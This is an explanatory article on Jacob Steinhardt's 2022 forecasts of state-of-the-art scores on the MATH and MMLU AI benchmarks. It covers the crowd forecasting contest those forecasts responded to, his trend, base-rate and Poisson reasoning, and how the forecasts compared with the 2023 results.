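# Jacob Steinhardt's "Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023" and His Forecasting Method

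## The 2021 forecasting contest and its first result

Jacob Steinhardt is a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. In July 2022 he published "Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023", an essay that predicted the highest scores any AI model would reach on two tests by 30 June 2023 and gave his reasons. In August 2021 his research group had commissioned a contest in which paid forecasters predicted scores on the same two tests, among others. By June 2022, when the first forecasts came due, AI had improved far faster on both tests than the forecasters had thought likely, which prompted Steinhardt to write the essay.

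Tests of this kind, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to score and compare AI models. The state of the art on a benchmark is the highest score that any eligible model has reached by a given date. Benchmarks suit forecasters because the answer is a single number, available on a known day, which leaves little room to argue about who was right.

### MATH and MMLU

The first of the two tests, MATH, is a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, set aside 5,000 of them for testing and left the rest for training. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is seven: one pair of yellows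 and six pairs of mixed colours. The model must produce the final answer itself rather than pick from a list, and a program checks whether it matches the correct one.

In 2021 the best model score on these problems was 6.9%, from a version of the language model GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2%. People did much better. Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

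Hendrycks and colleagues, including Steinhardt, also tried to predict how long the gap would last. They assumed that each tenfold increase in a model's size would add the same number of points to its score. On that trend, a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (adjustable numbers) to reach 40%, more than 10<sup>23</sup> times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion. They called that impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

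He also helped write the second test, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, described in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), come from practice exams and similar free material. One medical question describes a man whose blood calcium is low after a surgeon removed his cancerous thyroid and tied off several blood vessels in his neck. The model must pick which of four vessels the surgeon damaged.

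Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores 25%. Untrained workers recruited online scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile test-taker's score where exam boards publish one and an educated guess where they do not. The best models in 2020 scored between 40% and 50%, so they were already well above chance on MMLU, while their scores on MATH were still near zero. Forecasters had little past data from which to extrapolate a trend.

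### What a forecaster hands in

Each contestant submitted a probability distribution rather than a single number. A distribution is a curve that spreads 100% of the probability over the possible scores, and forecasters usually describe it with percentiles. If a forecaster's 50th percentile, or median, for MATH is 13% and the 95th is 20%, the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below 13% and has a 5% chance of being above 20%.

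Once the true score is known, we can look up its percentile in the forecast distribution. A result at the 60th percentile is unremarkable, but one beyond the 99th means either bad luck or a bad forecast, and we can't tell which from a single case. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true score nine times in ten. A forecaster can fail by centering the distribution in the wrong place or by making it too narrow, and we need to distinguish these two errors in what follows.

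### The contest

Steinhardt's group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, funded the contest. It opened in August 2021 and accepted entries until the end of September. Two of its six questions were about how much computing power countries and companies would use for AI. In each of the other four, forecasters predicted the state-of-the-art result on a benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

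The group chose two computer vision tests in addition to MATH and MMLU. Something Something v2 measures how well a model recognises actions in short video clips. The CIFAR-10 question was about robustness, meaning how often a model still classifies a small photograph correctly after an adversary has slightly altered its pixels to fool it.

Each question had $5,000 in prizes, divided among the four dates, with more for the later ones. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Hypermind typically pays forecasters using a proper scoring rule, a formula that earns them the most on average when they report the probabilities they believe.

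The crowd's central forecast was that the score on MATH would rise from its starting point of 6.9% to 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The yearly gains are roughly 6, 8, 10 and 21 points, so the crowd expected progress to speed up.

This was more than Steinhardt had expected. He had thought MATH would stay hard for models in the near future, and in August 2021 he wrote that reaching 80% by about 2028, as the crowd's path implied, "still just seems wild to me". He was not sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. Still, he assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and he raised his expectations for the next four years of AI.

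Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on several platforms, entered the contest and predicted slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. He thought Steinhardt deferred too readily to a crowd that anyone could join.

### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
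| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell far outside the crowd's 90% intervals, while the two vision results fell inside but near the edges. A 90% interval should miss one time in ten, so if the four questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss two or more only about 5% of the time. They were not quite independent, since better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses are somewhat weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 5% figure suggests. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence.

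Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it was consistent with AI capabilities advancing faster than safety. He may be right to worry, but this result is weak evidence because it comes from a single benchmark, where the shortfall was under four points and within the forecast's interval.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model further trained on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced it in *Minerva* on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, and gave the previous published best as 6.9%. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the state of the art would not have moved since 2021, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too *high*. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

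The crowd forecast roughly the score Minerva reached, but for three years later, so bad luck alone does not explain the miss. Moving the closing date by a day would only have shifted the miss to the next question, where the crowd expected 21%. Minerva's score also beat the forecast for 2024 and came within two points of the one for 2025. It passed the 40% mark with 540 billion parameters, less than a year and a half after the paper that had estimated this would take 10<sup>35</sup>. That paper did allow for new methods, and Minerva used some.

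That spring, DeepMind's model Chinchilla had already scored above the 63.4% that the crowd expected on MMLU for June 2023, so timing does not explain the crowd's miss.

### Were the forecasters just bad at this?

The results may mean that progress was surprising or that the contest was unreliable. Steinhardt raised the second possibility when he reported them, and he returned to the subject later that year in a workshop talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

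The prizes were small, averaging about $80 per participant for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly forecast, which was too little to pay for much time reading ML papers. Because the prize pool was fixed, forecasters who explained a good argument in public also helped their rivals win a share of it. Lifland complained that the question pages contained very little discussion.

Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution users could enter, and the limit varied from question to question for no reason that Lifland could see. He wanted much longer tails on all his forecasts than it allowed. His notes on MMLU include the line "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of width.) A contestant who commented on Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, also remembered the cap as a severe constraint on some predictions. Hypermind plotted the current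 score next to the question, and the same contestant suspected that this had pulled less informed forecasters down towards that score.

A cap on the width of forecasts makes a crowd look more certain than it is, but it does much less to explain why the middle of the distribution was too low, by ten points on MMLU. After the results came in, Lifland estimated how much the cap had mattered. For MATH, he had not used all the width the interface allowed, and he thought it 90% likely that the result would have beaten his 95th percentile even with a better interface. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that freer tails would have brought the result inside his own 90% interval, and perhaps the crowd's. These are one participant's guesses made after the fact, but he had no motive to flatter himself, since he called his own MATH forecast quite poor. By his estimates, the cap is a fair partial excuse for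 the MMLU miss and almost none for the MATH miss.

The remaining possible explanation is the forecasters' skill. Hypermind's regulars mostly forecast geopolitics, and Steinhardt later said that the particular forecasters he got seemed either not very good at AI questions or not to be trying hard enough. The crowd missed on MMLU a second time in its forecasts for 2023, which gives his remark some support.

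But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he picked for its track record and interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Its members used a tool that put no limits on the shape of their distribution. Minerva's 50.3% was at around the 75th percentile of their forecast, meaning they had given only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score higher than that by 2026.

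Samotsvety made no forecast for 2022, so how surprised its members should have been is an inference, though a safe one. It is also worth setting their number beside the crowd's. The cheap Hypermind crowd had a median of 52% for 2025. The expensive group put its median for the year after that somewhere below 50.3%. Lifland, too, was lower than the crowd. On this evidence, better forecasters would have missed MATH by more. (Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so these are not two fully separate checks.)

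Owain Evans, an AI researcher, made a criticism that applies to all of them. In 2021 hardly anyone had tried to get a good score on MATH. The published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without techniques that later helped, such as majority vote (sampling many answers and keeping the most common one). When so few methods have been tried, a low score is weak evidence about what is possible, so the forecast should be very wide. Evans thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a one-in-twenty chance, though he admitted that this was easy to say in hindsight.

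### Would ML researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt also concluded that the forecasters had done badly and that the median ML researcher would probably have done worse. If he is right about researchers, that matters because most people rely on researchers' opinions to judge where AI is going.

Steinhardt reasoned that he would have missed by more than the crowd did, because in August 2021 he had written that its MATH forecasts were surprisingly high. He also believed that he expected faster progress than the typical researcher ("somewhat" faster by his own estimate, much faster according to some of his students), so the typical researcher would have missed by even more. He added that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond anything models could do.

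The first step is well supported, even though Steinhardt never wrote down a full distribution of his own. The second rests on his impression of his colleagues, whom nobody had surveyed. The best written evidence for it is probably the MATH paper, which had eight authors and included an estimate of 10<sup>35</sup> parameters, but that estimate was about scaling up existing methods and gave no date.

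In 2023 Steinhardt took back much of the claim. He explained that the expert "forecasts" he had been thinking of came from "informal hallway conversations", and that experts who gave formal numbers with a little money at stake did better than he had expected. In July 2022 he had proposed a test of the claim, inviting ML researchers who wanted to defend their reputation to register predictions for the coming year, and he registered his own on 17 July.

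## Steinhardt's method at work: the MATH forecast

Steinhardt teaches a forecasting course at Berkeley, and his July 2022 forecasts follow the method he teaches there. *Course Overview*, the first chapter of the course notes, describes three steps. The forecaster first forms a worldview, meaning a rough understanding of what moves the quantity being forecast. The forecaster then lists considerations, the specific facts and arguments that bear on the answer, and finally combines them into a calibrated probability distribution.

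The example in the notes is a forecast, made on 17 January 2022, of how many confirmed Covid cases would be reported a week later. The worldview covers how epidemics spread, how people change their behaviour as cases rise and how testing works. The considerations include the current count, its growth rate and any backlog of tests. The last step relies heavily on intuition, which students train by comparing their stated probabilities with what happens. According to the notes, after students have trained for a few hours, forecasts that are far off are usually caused by a missing consideration rather than a statistical error.

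Steinhardt's research group spent one hour on the forecasts. Its members brainstormed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down first forecasts, discussed them and revised them. This is close to the Delphi method, which Steinhardt and Jagadeesan describe in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, another chapter of the notes. In that method, forecasters first work alone, then share their numbers and reasons, update their forecasts, and average the final answers. Steinhardt skipped the averaging and published his own numbers.

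Benchmark scores rise when someone publishes a better model or a better way of using one. So the group wanted to know how fast MATH scores had been rising, which improvements were feasible, and whether anyone would work on them.

### The trend and the slowdown

The quickest way to forecast is trend extrapolation, which assumes that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. The course's term for this is first-order approximation. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* contrasts it with zeroth-order approximation, which assumes that the quantity will stay about the same.

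The record on MATH was 6.9% on 5 March 2021 and 50.3% on 30 June 2022. Steinhardt calculated a gain of 2.9 points a month, which would bring the record to 85.1% after another twelve months. He seems to have divided by 15 months, but the two dates are nearly 16 months apart, so the rate was about 2.7 points a month and the extrapolation should have been 83%. The error makes little difference to what follows.

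He did not believe the extrapolation anyway. Fast trends run into limits, which the course calls saturation. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, for instance, and at that rate it would make up more than half of the American economy by 2035. A test score has an even harder limit, and the straight line for MATH would have passed 100% around the end of 2023. (The best score on 1 January 2025 was 94.8%, the figure that resolved a forecasting question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.)

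The usual remedy is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and flattens near its ceiling. It is steepest in the middle, which the record on MATH had just reached. A sigmoid drawn through the two records with a ceiling of 100% gives 88% for June 2023, which is higher than the straight line gives. So the ceiling alone was no reason to expect progress to slow that year.

Steinhardt expected progress to slow because a chart of past progress on other benchmarks showed that an immediate huge gain was often followed by slower ones. On one benchmark, the best score went from 67% to 86% within a month or two, then took four months to pass 90%. In some cases, progress had almost stopped after the first jump. He expected a milder slowdown on MATH because so many easy improvements remained, and guessed that progress would be 60% as fast as before. Multiplying the expected gain of 35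 points by 0.6 gives a gain of 21 points and a forecast of 71%, or 70% with the corrected rate.

The 60% factor is a guess, and the forecast is fairly sensitive to it. A factor of 50% gives a forecast of 68%, and a factor of 75% gives 76%.

Steinhardt didn't use one further argument for a slowdown. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the paper on Google's Minerva, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's latest public model on MATH. It scored 19.1% with a single attempt at each problem, nearly three times the published record of 6.9%. The record therefore understated what models could do by mid-2022, and some of the climb to 50.3% was a one-time gain from researchers catching up on a neglected test.

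### How Minerva worked

To judge which improvements were left, the group reviewed how Minerva had reached its score. Google started with PaLM, a general language model that scored 8.8% on MATH, and trained it further on a dataset of 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text (a token is a word or part of one). Google's web scraper kept the formulas, which most scrapers lose when they clean up a page.

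At test time, the prompt contained four solved problems as examples. Minerva then wrote out a solution step by step before giving an answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. With one solution per problem, the largest version scored 33.6%.

The rest of the gain came from taking a majority vote among 64 solutions to each problem. Voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but few ways to get it right, so wrong answers are spread out and the correct answer tends to get the most votes. Of the 41.5 points between PaLM and Minerva, about 25 came from training on mathematics and 17 from voting.

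### Where more points could come from

Steinhardt also saw the most room for improvement in voting. Sampling more solutions would not help much, since Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 samples already gave 97% of the accuracy that a very large number would. But a better way of choosing among the solutions might help a lot. With 256 attempts at each problem, the middle-sized version of Minerva reached the right answer at least once on 84.5% of the problems, though sometimes through bad reasoning. After checking a sample by hand, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model had solved at least 68% of the problems with correct reasoning, while majority vote picked the right answer on only 43.4%. A perfect method of choosing would therefore gain about 25 points, and Steinhardt found it easy to imagine gaining 8.

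He next considered more training on mathematics, which he thought might add around 5 points. Google had trained the largest Minerva on only 26 billion tokens of this material, less than one full pass, but had trained the smaller versions on several passes. He was less hopeful about finding new text, because his group estimated that the preprint server arXiv held about 20 billion tokens of mathematics in total, and Minerva's training data already included 21 billion tokens from there.

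A better-trained base model could add about 4 more points. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla had shown that developers were training large models, including PaLM, on too little text for their size. Steinhardt estimated that correcting this would be like making PaLM four times larger. The largest Minerva model was 8.7 times the size of the middle one and scored 7 points higher. If equal ratios in size add equal numbers of points, a fourfold increase would add 4.5 points.

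Steinhardt thought better chain-of-thought prompting might add 3 to 5 points, and possibly 10. He expected a still larger model to add a couple of points and cleaner web data to add a little. He also considered two tools that had helped with GSM8K, a set of easier mathematical word problems. A calculator had added 4 points to PaLM's score there, and he gave a 50% chance that someone would try one on MATH if a large company published a paper on mathematics at all. A verifier, a second model trained to judge whether a solution is correct, had added 20 points to GPT-3's score on GSM8K. But MATH problems are more varied, and he doubted that anyone would build a good verifier for them within the year.

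The middle values of his main estimates add up to about 23 points. He did not expect every improvement to happen, but he allowed for surprises. Assuming Google or another large organisation tried to raise the score, he forecast a gain of 14 points (to 64%) at the 25th percentile, 21 points (to 71%) at the 50th and 28 points (to 78%) at the 80th.

Steinhardt used Minerva's remaining errors as a rough check. His group estimated that about 30% of them were calculation slips, worth some 15 points and probably easy to fix. Lewkowycz and colleagues had sorted 201 failures of the smallest Minerva and attributed a similar share, 70, to wrong calculations and 82 to wrong reasoning. However, the middle-sized version had solved all of these problems, so the sample is a better guide to errors that had already gone away than to those that remained. Steinhardt also noted that the problems the largest Minerva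 still failed were harder on average, so fixing the arithmetic would not always have produced a right answer.

### The chance that nothing happens

All of this assumes that somebody publishes a better result. Steinhardt counted papers to estimate the chance that nobody would. He found six language models that had set broad new records since the beginning of 2019, from GPT-2 to PaLM, or about 1.7 a year. He then treated the arrival of new models as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average is λ events a year, the chance of *k* events in a given year is λ<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−λ</sup>/*k*!, and the chance of none is e<sup>−λ</sup>. With λ = 1.7, this gives 18% for no new model, 31% for one and 26% for two.

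For large papers aimed specifically at mathematics he had no good count and guessed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none.

If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of getting neither would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. Steinhardt thought they were probably correlated, since whatever held back one might well hold back the other, so he doubled the figure to 12%. That is halfway between 6% and 18%, which would be the chance if years without new language models never had mathematics papers either. He also allowed for the possibility that a new language model would appear but its developers would not test it on MATH, or would fall short of Minerva's record because they did not use its methods.

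The formula is precise, but the 18% it gives depends on a list of six papers and a guess. The weakest part is the assumption of a constant rate. Three of the six language models came out between December 2021 and April 2022, after a gap of 19 months. The 18% is too high if the field was speeding up, but it may be too low if papers simply come in bunches.

### Putting the numbers together

Steinhardt now had two estimates of 71%, one from the trend and one from the list of improvements. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both relied on the argument that many easy improvements remained, which was part of his reason for choosing a mild slowdown factor in the trend estimate.

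Steinhardt's course gives a formula for combining several estimates. If the estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best average gives each one a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error, so an estimate that is twice as uncertain gets a quarter of the weight. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan say the formula is hard to use literally because real errors are rarely independent. For MATH, Steinhardt combined the estimates by intuition.

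To check his intuition, we can suppose there is a 12% chance of almost no progress and an 88% chance that his distribution for the list of improvements holds. The median of this mixture is about 69%. Steinhardt's first distribution had a median of 71%, with 55% at the 12th percentile, 63% at the 33rd, 80% at the 80th and 89% at the 90th. The lower part almost exactly matches the mixture. The middle and top are a little higher, which fits another item on his list. He had underestimated progress before, most recently in the 2022 contest, and thought he should perhaps adjust upwards.

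Then he looked at other people's forecasts. On Metaculus, a public platform that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast, the median was 74% and the 75th percentile was 83%. He moved his own forecast towards the community's and registered the numbers in the second column.

| Percentile | First forecast | Registered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | – | 55% |
| 12th | 55% | – |
| 33rd | 63% | 66% |
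| 50th | 71% | 73% |
| 80th | 80% | 84% |
| 90th | 89% | 90% |

The case for moving towards other forecasters is partly mathematical. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan show in *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* that, under common scoring rules, the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the average of their scores. In their Spring 2022 class, the mean of the students' forecasts on five questions beat 91.5% of the students. Averaging isn't guaranteed to improve on the better of two forecasts, however, and it didn't for the MATH forecast.

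### The result

The best eligible score on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's registered forecast and, by interpolation, at about the 47th percentile of his first forecast. Moving towards Metaculus therefore made his median two points less accurate, which is far too little to count against the practice. His guess that progress would slow also held up very well, as scores rose at 59% of the corrected earlier rate.

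The score came from an experiment in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023). A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote among them scored 69.6%. The researchers mainly wanted a better way to choose among the solutions, so they trained a reward model, a verifier of the kind Steinhardt had considered, to judge every step. Taking the solution it rated highest raised the score to 78.2%.

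Steinhardt excluded the higher score, which came from the reward model, and accepted the one from majority vote. The forecasting question allowed any training that did not use the test set, but Lightman and colleagues had added 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems to their training data. They scored their models only on the other 500, which is a fair way to compare methods, but the training still broke the question's rule. Steinhardt was judging his own forecast, which he had admitted was awkward, but he had little to gain from excluding the higher score, because 78.2% would have been at about the 64th percentile of his forecast.

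Steinhardt was wrong to doubt that anyone would build a good verifier for MATH in time, but he was right about how much a better selection method could add. He had found a gain of 8 points easy to imagine, and the reward model beat majority vote by 8.6 points.

A good percentile on one question is weak evidence of skill, and this one also depended on timing. Minerva held the record until *Let's Verify Step by Step* came out in May 2023. If the question had closed at the end of April, the answer would have been 50.3%, below Steinhardt's 10th percentile. In August, commenters on his review pointed to a new score of 84.3%, at his 80th percentile, from GPT-4 with a tool for running code, but they disagreed about whether the rules allowed such tools. The 69.6% also has a margin of error of about four points either way, if the 500 problems were a random sample of the test set.

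### Was he right for the right reasons?

Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could check it as well as the final number. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he divided the gain among its likely causes, which we can compare with his expectations.

| Source of gain | Expected in July 2022 (points) | Estimated afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers better than by majority vote | 8, at most 25 | 0 (not eligible) |
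| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Base model trained on enough text for its size | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More pretraining data in a larger model | not considered | 2 |

The estimates in the last column add up to 18 points, the total he gave, but the two scores differ by 19.3. The larger number of votes may explain some of the remaining 1.3 points, since going from 64 samples to a very large number could add a point or two.

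These are guesses, as he said himself. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data, and nobody had run experiments to separate the causes. The 8 points for step-by-step reasoning are the least certain. Before testing, Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 on solutions it had written to training problems, keeping only those with correct answers. Their only aim was to make it write each step on a new line. Steinhardt thought this training had probably raised accuracy too, because a similar technique had lifted another model from 74% to 82% on GSM8K.

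But GSM8K is much easier than MATH, and some evidence points the other way. When Lewkowycz and colleagues trained Minerva on MATH's example solutions, its score did not improve, although PaLM's did. They suggested that such training adds less once a model has seen plenty of good mathematical text. Their method was slightly different, so this result isn't conclusive. But if 8 points is too many, the base model must have contributed more than the 11 points Steinhardt gave it. He had allowed about 6 points for a larger and better-trained base model, so he would have underestimated plain scaling by more than he realised.

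Steinhardt named two oversights. First, his estimate of the gain from a larger model held the data fixed, but developers usually train a larger model on more data as well, which brings a further gain. Second, he had listed only improvements on Minerva, but a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respect. GPT-4's extra mathematical training used only 1.5 billion tokens, against Minerva's 26 billion. He put the loss at just one point because Lightman and colleagues had filtered their data more carefully and GPT-4 may have seen a good deal of mathematics earlier in its training. His course warns about missing considerations like these. The two had opposite effects on the forecast, and by his estimates the net change was one point.

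## The MMLU forecast and the choice of base rate

Steinhardt based his MMLU forecast more on how fast scores had been rising than on a list of possible improvements. More researchers had worked on MMLU than on MATH, and its best score had risen in several steps rather than one jump. He also saw fewer obvious ways to raise the score. He expected most of the gains to come from general improvements to language models, since MMLU seemed unlikely to attract special effort.

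A past rate of progress is one kind of base rate, which is how often or how fast something has happened in comparable cases. A base rate depends on which cases the forecaster counts as comparable, called the reference class. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter of Steinhardt's course notes, illustrates this by asking in November 2021 whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Excluding the five presidents who left office earlier in their terms than the point Biden had reached gives 92%, and mortality tables for a man of 78 give 85%. These answers are close together, so the choice of reference class matters little in this example, but it made a large difference for MMLU.

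### Which months to count

Steinhardt looked at past scores on MMLU's leaderboard, focusing on few-shot results, in which the prompt contains a few solved questions but the model gets no extra training for the test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in July 2020, DeepMind's Gopher 60.0% in December 2021 and Chinchilla 67.5% in March 2022. He listed the first three time windows below, said it wasn't clear which was best, and chose about 1.2 points a month. He didn't show the calculation, but the full span from GPT-3 to Chinchilla gives that figure.

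| Window | Gain in points | Points a month | June 2023 score at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2022 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 98% |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 11.1 | 0.8 | 77% |
| July 2020 to December 2021 | 16.1 | 0.95 | 79% |
| July 2020 to March 2022 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 82% |

The last column adds twelve months of progress to the record of 67.5%. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by about 20 points solely because of the choice of months.

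The shortest window is the least trustworthy. It ran from 8 December to 29 March, which is closer to four months than three, so the rate was about 2.1 points a month. It also includes only one improvement, from Gopher to Chinchilla. As *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) explains, DeepMind used the same amount of computation to train both models, but made Chinchilla a quarter of Gopher's size and trained it on about four times as much text. Developers can correct that imbalance between model size and training text only once, so a forecaster should not expect a similar gain every few months.

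The window that starts in October 2020 has a different problem. Its starting score of 48.9% came from UnifiedQA, which Hendrycks and colleagues tested without further training. But its developers had already trained it on other question-and-answer datasets, so the window's starting and ending scores come from different kinds of model. If models like UnifiedQA count, the leaderboard also had a fine-tuned GPT-3 (one with extra training) at 53.9% in July 2020. The record rose by only 0.7 points a month from that score, and the trend would reach 76% by June 2023. The forecasting question excluded only models trained specifically on MMLU data, so concentrating on few-shot results was also a choice.

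The course notes warn that choices like these let forecasters' biases affect their forecasts. They cite an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. The article put him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was zero, which the article raised to 3% because Trump was polling well. The notes suggest either using the simplest class available and adjusting only for factors that are objective and obviously important, or averaging over many ways of defining the class so that no single choice dominates.

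For MMLU, the simplest class is probably the whole run of few-shot records, which gives 1.2 points a month. Averaging the three windows Steinhardt listed gives 1.4, or 1.3 if the length of the shortest window is corrected. Philosophers call the choice of class the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach proposed a stricter rule in 1949, which was to use the narrowest class that still yields reliable statistics. That rule would also exclude the shortest window. So 1.2 was a sensible choice, although it rests on only three records.

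### A head start from Minerva

Steinhardt did not start his forecast from the record of 67.5%. Lewkowycz and colleagues had tested Minerva on the 19 MMLU subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. With a majority vote among 16 answers, it scored 75.0% on them, against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the other 38 would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

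and score 74.2%. In a sense, Steinhardt argued, MMLU performance was already at that level. No such model existed, however. Google had Minerva and its sister company DeepMind had Chinchilla, so at least one of them would have to train something new. He gave about a 65% chance that somebody would combine the two sets of strengths within the year. More than half of the 6.7 points came from voting, since Minerva scored 63.9% without it, which would have added only 3 points.

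He thought MMLU was past its huge first gains, so he expected progress to continue at 75% of its past rate, compared with 60% for MATH. That gives a gain of 1.2 × 12 × 0.75 = 10.8 points, from 74.2% to 85%. His shorter list of specific improvements included calculators, better step-by-step prompting and retrieval, in which a model looks up facts in an outside source. From the list, he estimated a gain of about 5 points, for a score of 79%. Combining the two estimates, he leaned towards a median of 83%.

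Adding a year's trend to 74.2% probably counts some progress twice. The trend measures how fast developers turned new ideas into higher records. If one of them had combined Minerva's strengths with Chinchilla's that year, the gain would have been part of the year's normal progress. Adding the same 10.8 points to the actual record gives 78.3%.

In Steinhardt's defence, Minerva already existed, so its gains arguably belonged to the past year even though the record did not yet include them. The start of the trend then needs the same adjustment, because GPT-3's few-shot score in July 2020 was ten points below its fine-tuned score. Progress between the two higher figures, 53.9% and 74.2%, was about 0.9 points a month, and a year at 75% of that rate gives 82%.

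Steinhardt arrived at 82% too, by another route. He allowed for the 18% chance, from his MATH forecast, that no new record-setting language model would appear, in which case he expected the score to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%. His final distribution had 74% at the 18th percentile, 77% at the 25th, 82% at the 50th and 89% at the 75th. It was close to the Metaculus community's forecast, so he left it alone. (Hypermind's median was 72.5%, which he thought too low.)

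The allowance should have been slightly larger. If 18% of the probability lies below a score of 74%, and the other 82% has a median score of 83%, the chance of a score below 83% is 18% plus half of 82%, or 59%. In the distribution he registered, that chance is about 54%.

Adding 1.2 points a month to the actual record, with no slowdown or head start, also gives Steinhardt's median of 82%. His adjustments were each large, but they cancelled out.

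### The result and the two slowdown factors

GPT-4 set the record of 86.4% in March 2023, at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the previous best was 75.2%, from Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with further training. If the deadline had been at the start of March, the result would have been at about his 21st percentile. OpenAI also searched GPT-4's training text for a sample of MMLU questions and found about 0.6% of them, too few to affect the score much.

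The record had risen by 18.9 points in the year, so progress on MMLU did not slow at all.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rate, points a month | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Share of that rate Steinhardt expected to continue | 60% | 75% |
| Actual rate to June 2023, points a month | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Share that did continue | 59% | 131% |

The 131% figure also depends on the time window. Chinchilla had set the previous record three months before the year began. Spreading the gain over all 15 months gives 1.3 points a month, which is still slightly above the earlier rate.

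Steinhardt was right that MMLU would slow less than MATH, but he had little reason to expect MMLU to slow at all. Part of the earlier gain on MATH was a one-off, while the gain on MMLU came from a series of larger or better-trained models, which developers were still building. Steinhardt himself writes in *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* that most people underestimate how long trends last. Still, one year is weak evidence, because GPT-4 alone raised the record by 11.2 points. If OpenAI had released it in July 2023, the same year might well have looked like a slowdown.

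Starting from 74.2%, which was 6.7 points above the actual record, offset most of this error. Applied to the actual record, the 75% factor gives 78.3%, which is 8 points too low. The higher starting point brought the trend estimate to within 1.4 points of the result. One could argue that progress did slow, to 85% of its earlier rate, if 74.2% was the true starting point. That is generous, because more than half of the 6.7 points came from voting, which OpenAI did not use for GPT-4's score.

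### Was the reasoning right?

In his 2023 review, Steinhardt rated his reasoning on MMLU as fairly good. He had expected general improvements to language models to drive the gains, and he concluded that the main improvement had been scaling up, though he had probably underestimated it slightly. Retrieval, to which he had given a 20% chance, played no part in GPT-4's result. Better prompting did not either, since OpenAI used the standard prompt with five solved questions and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

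As on MATH, the conclusion about scale is an inference, because OpenAI published so little about how it built GPT-4, but it has some indirect support. On a set of multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and 74.0% afterwards, so nearly all of its ability on them came from the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. But more computation, better data and better methods can all improve that stage, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. OpenAI included some practice problems from MATH and GSM8K, but they were a tiny fraction of the training text. It is therefore hard to say whether GPT-4 was the combination of Chinchilla and Minerva that Steinhardt had thought likely.

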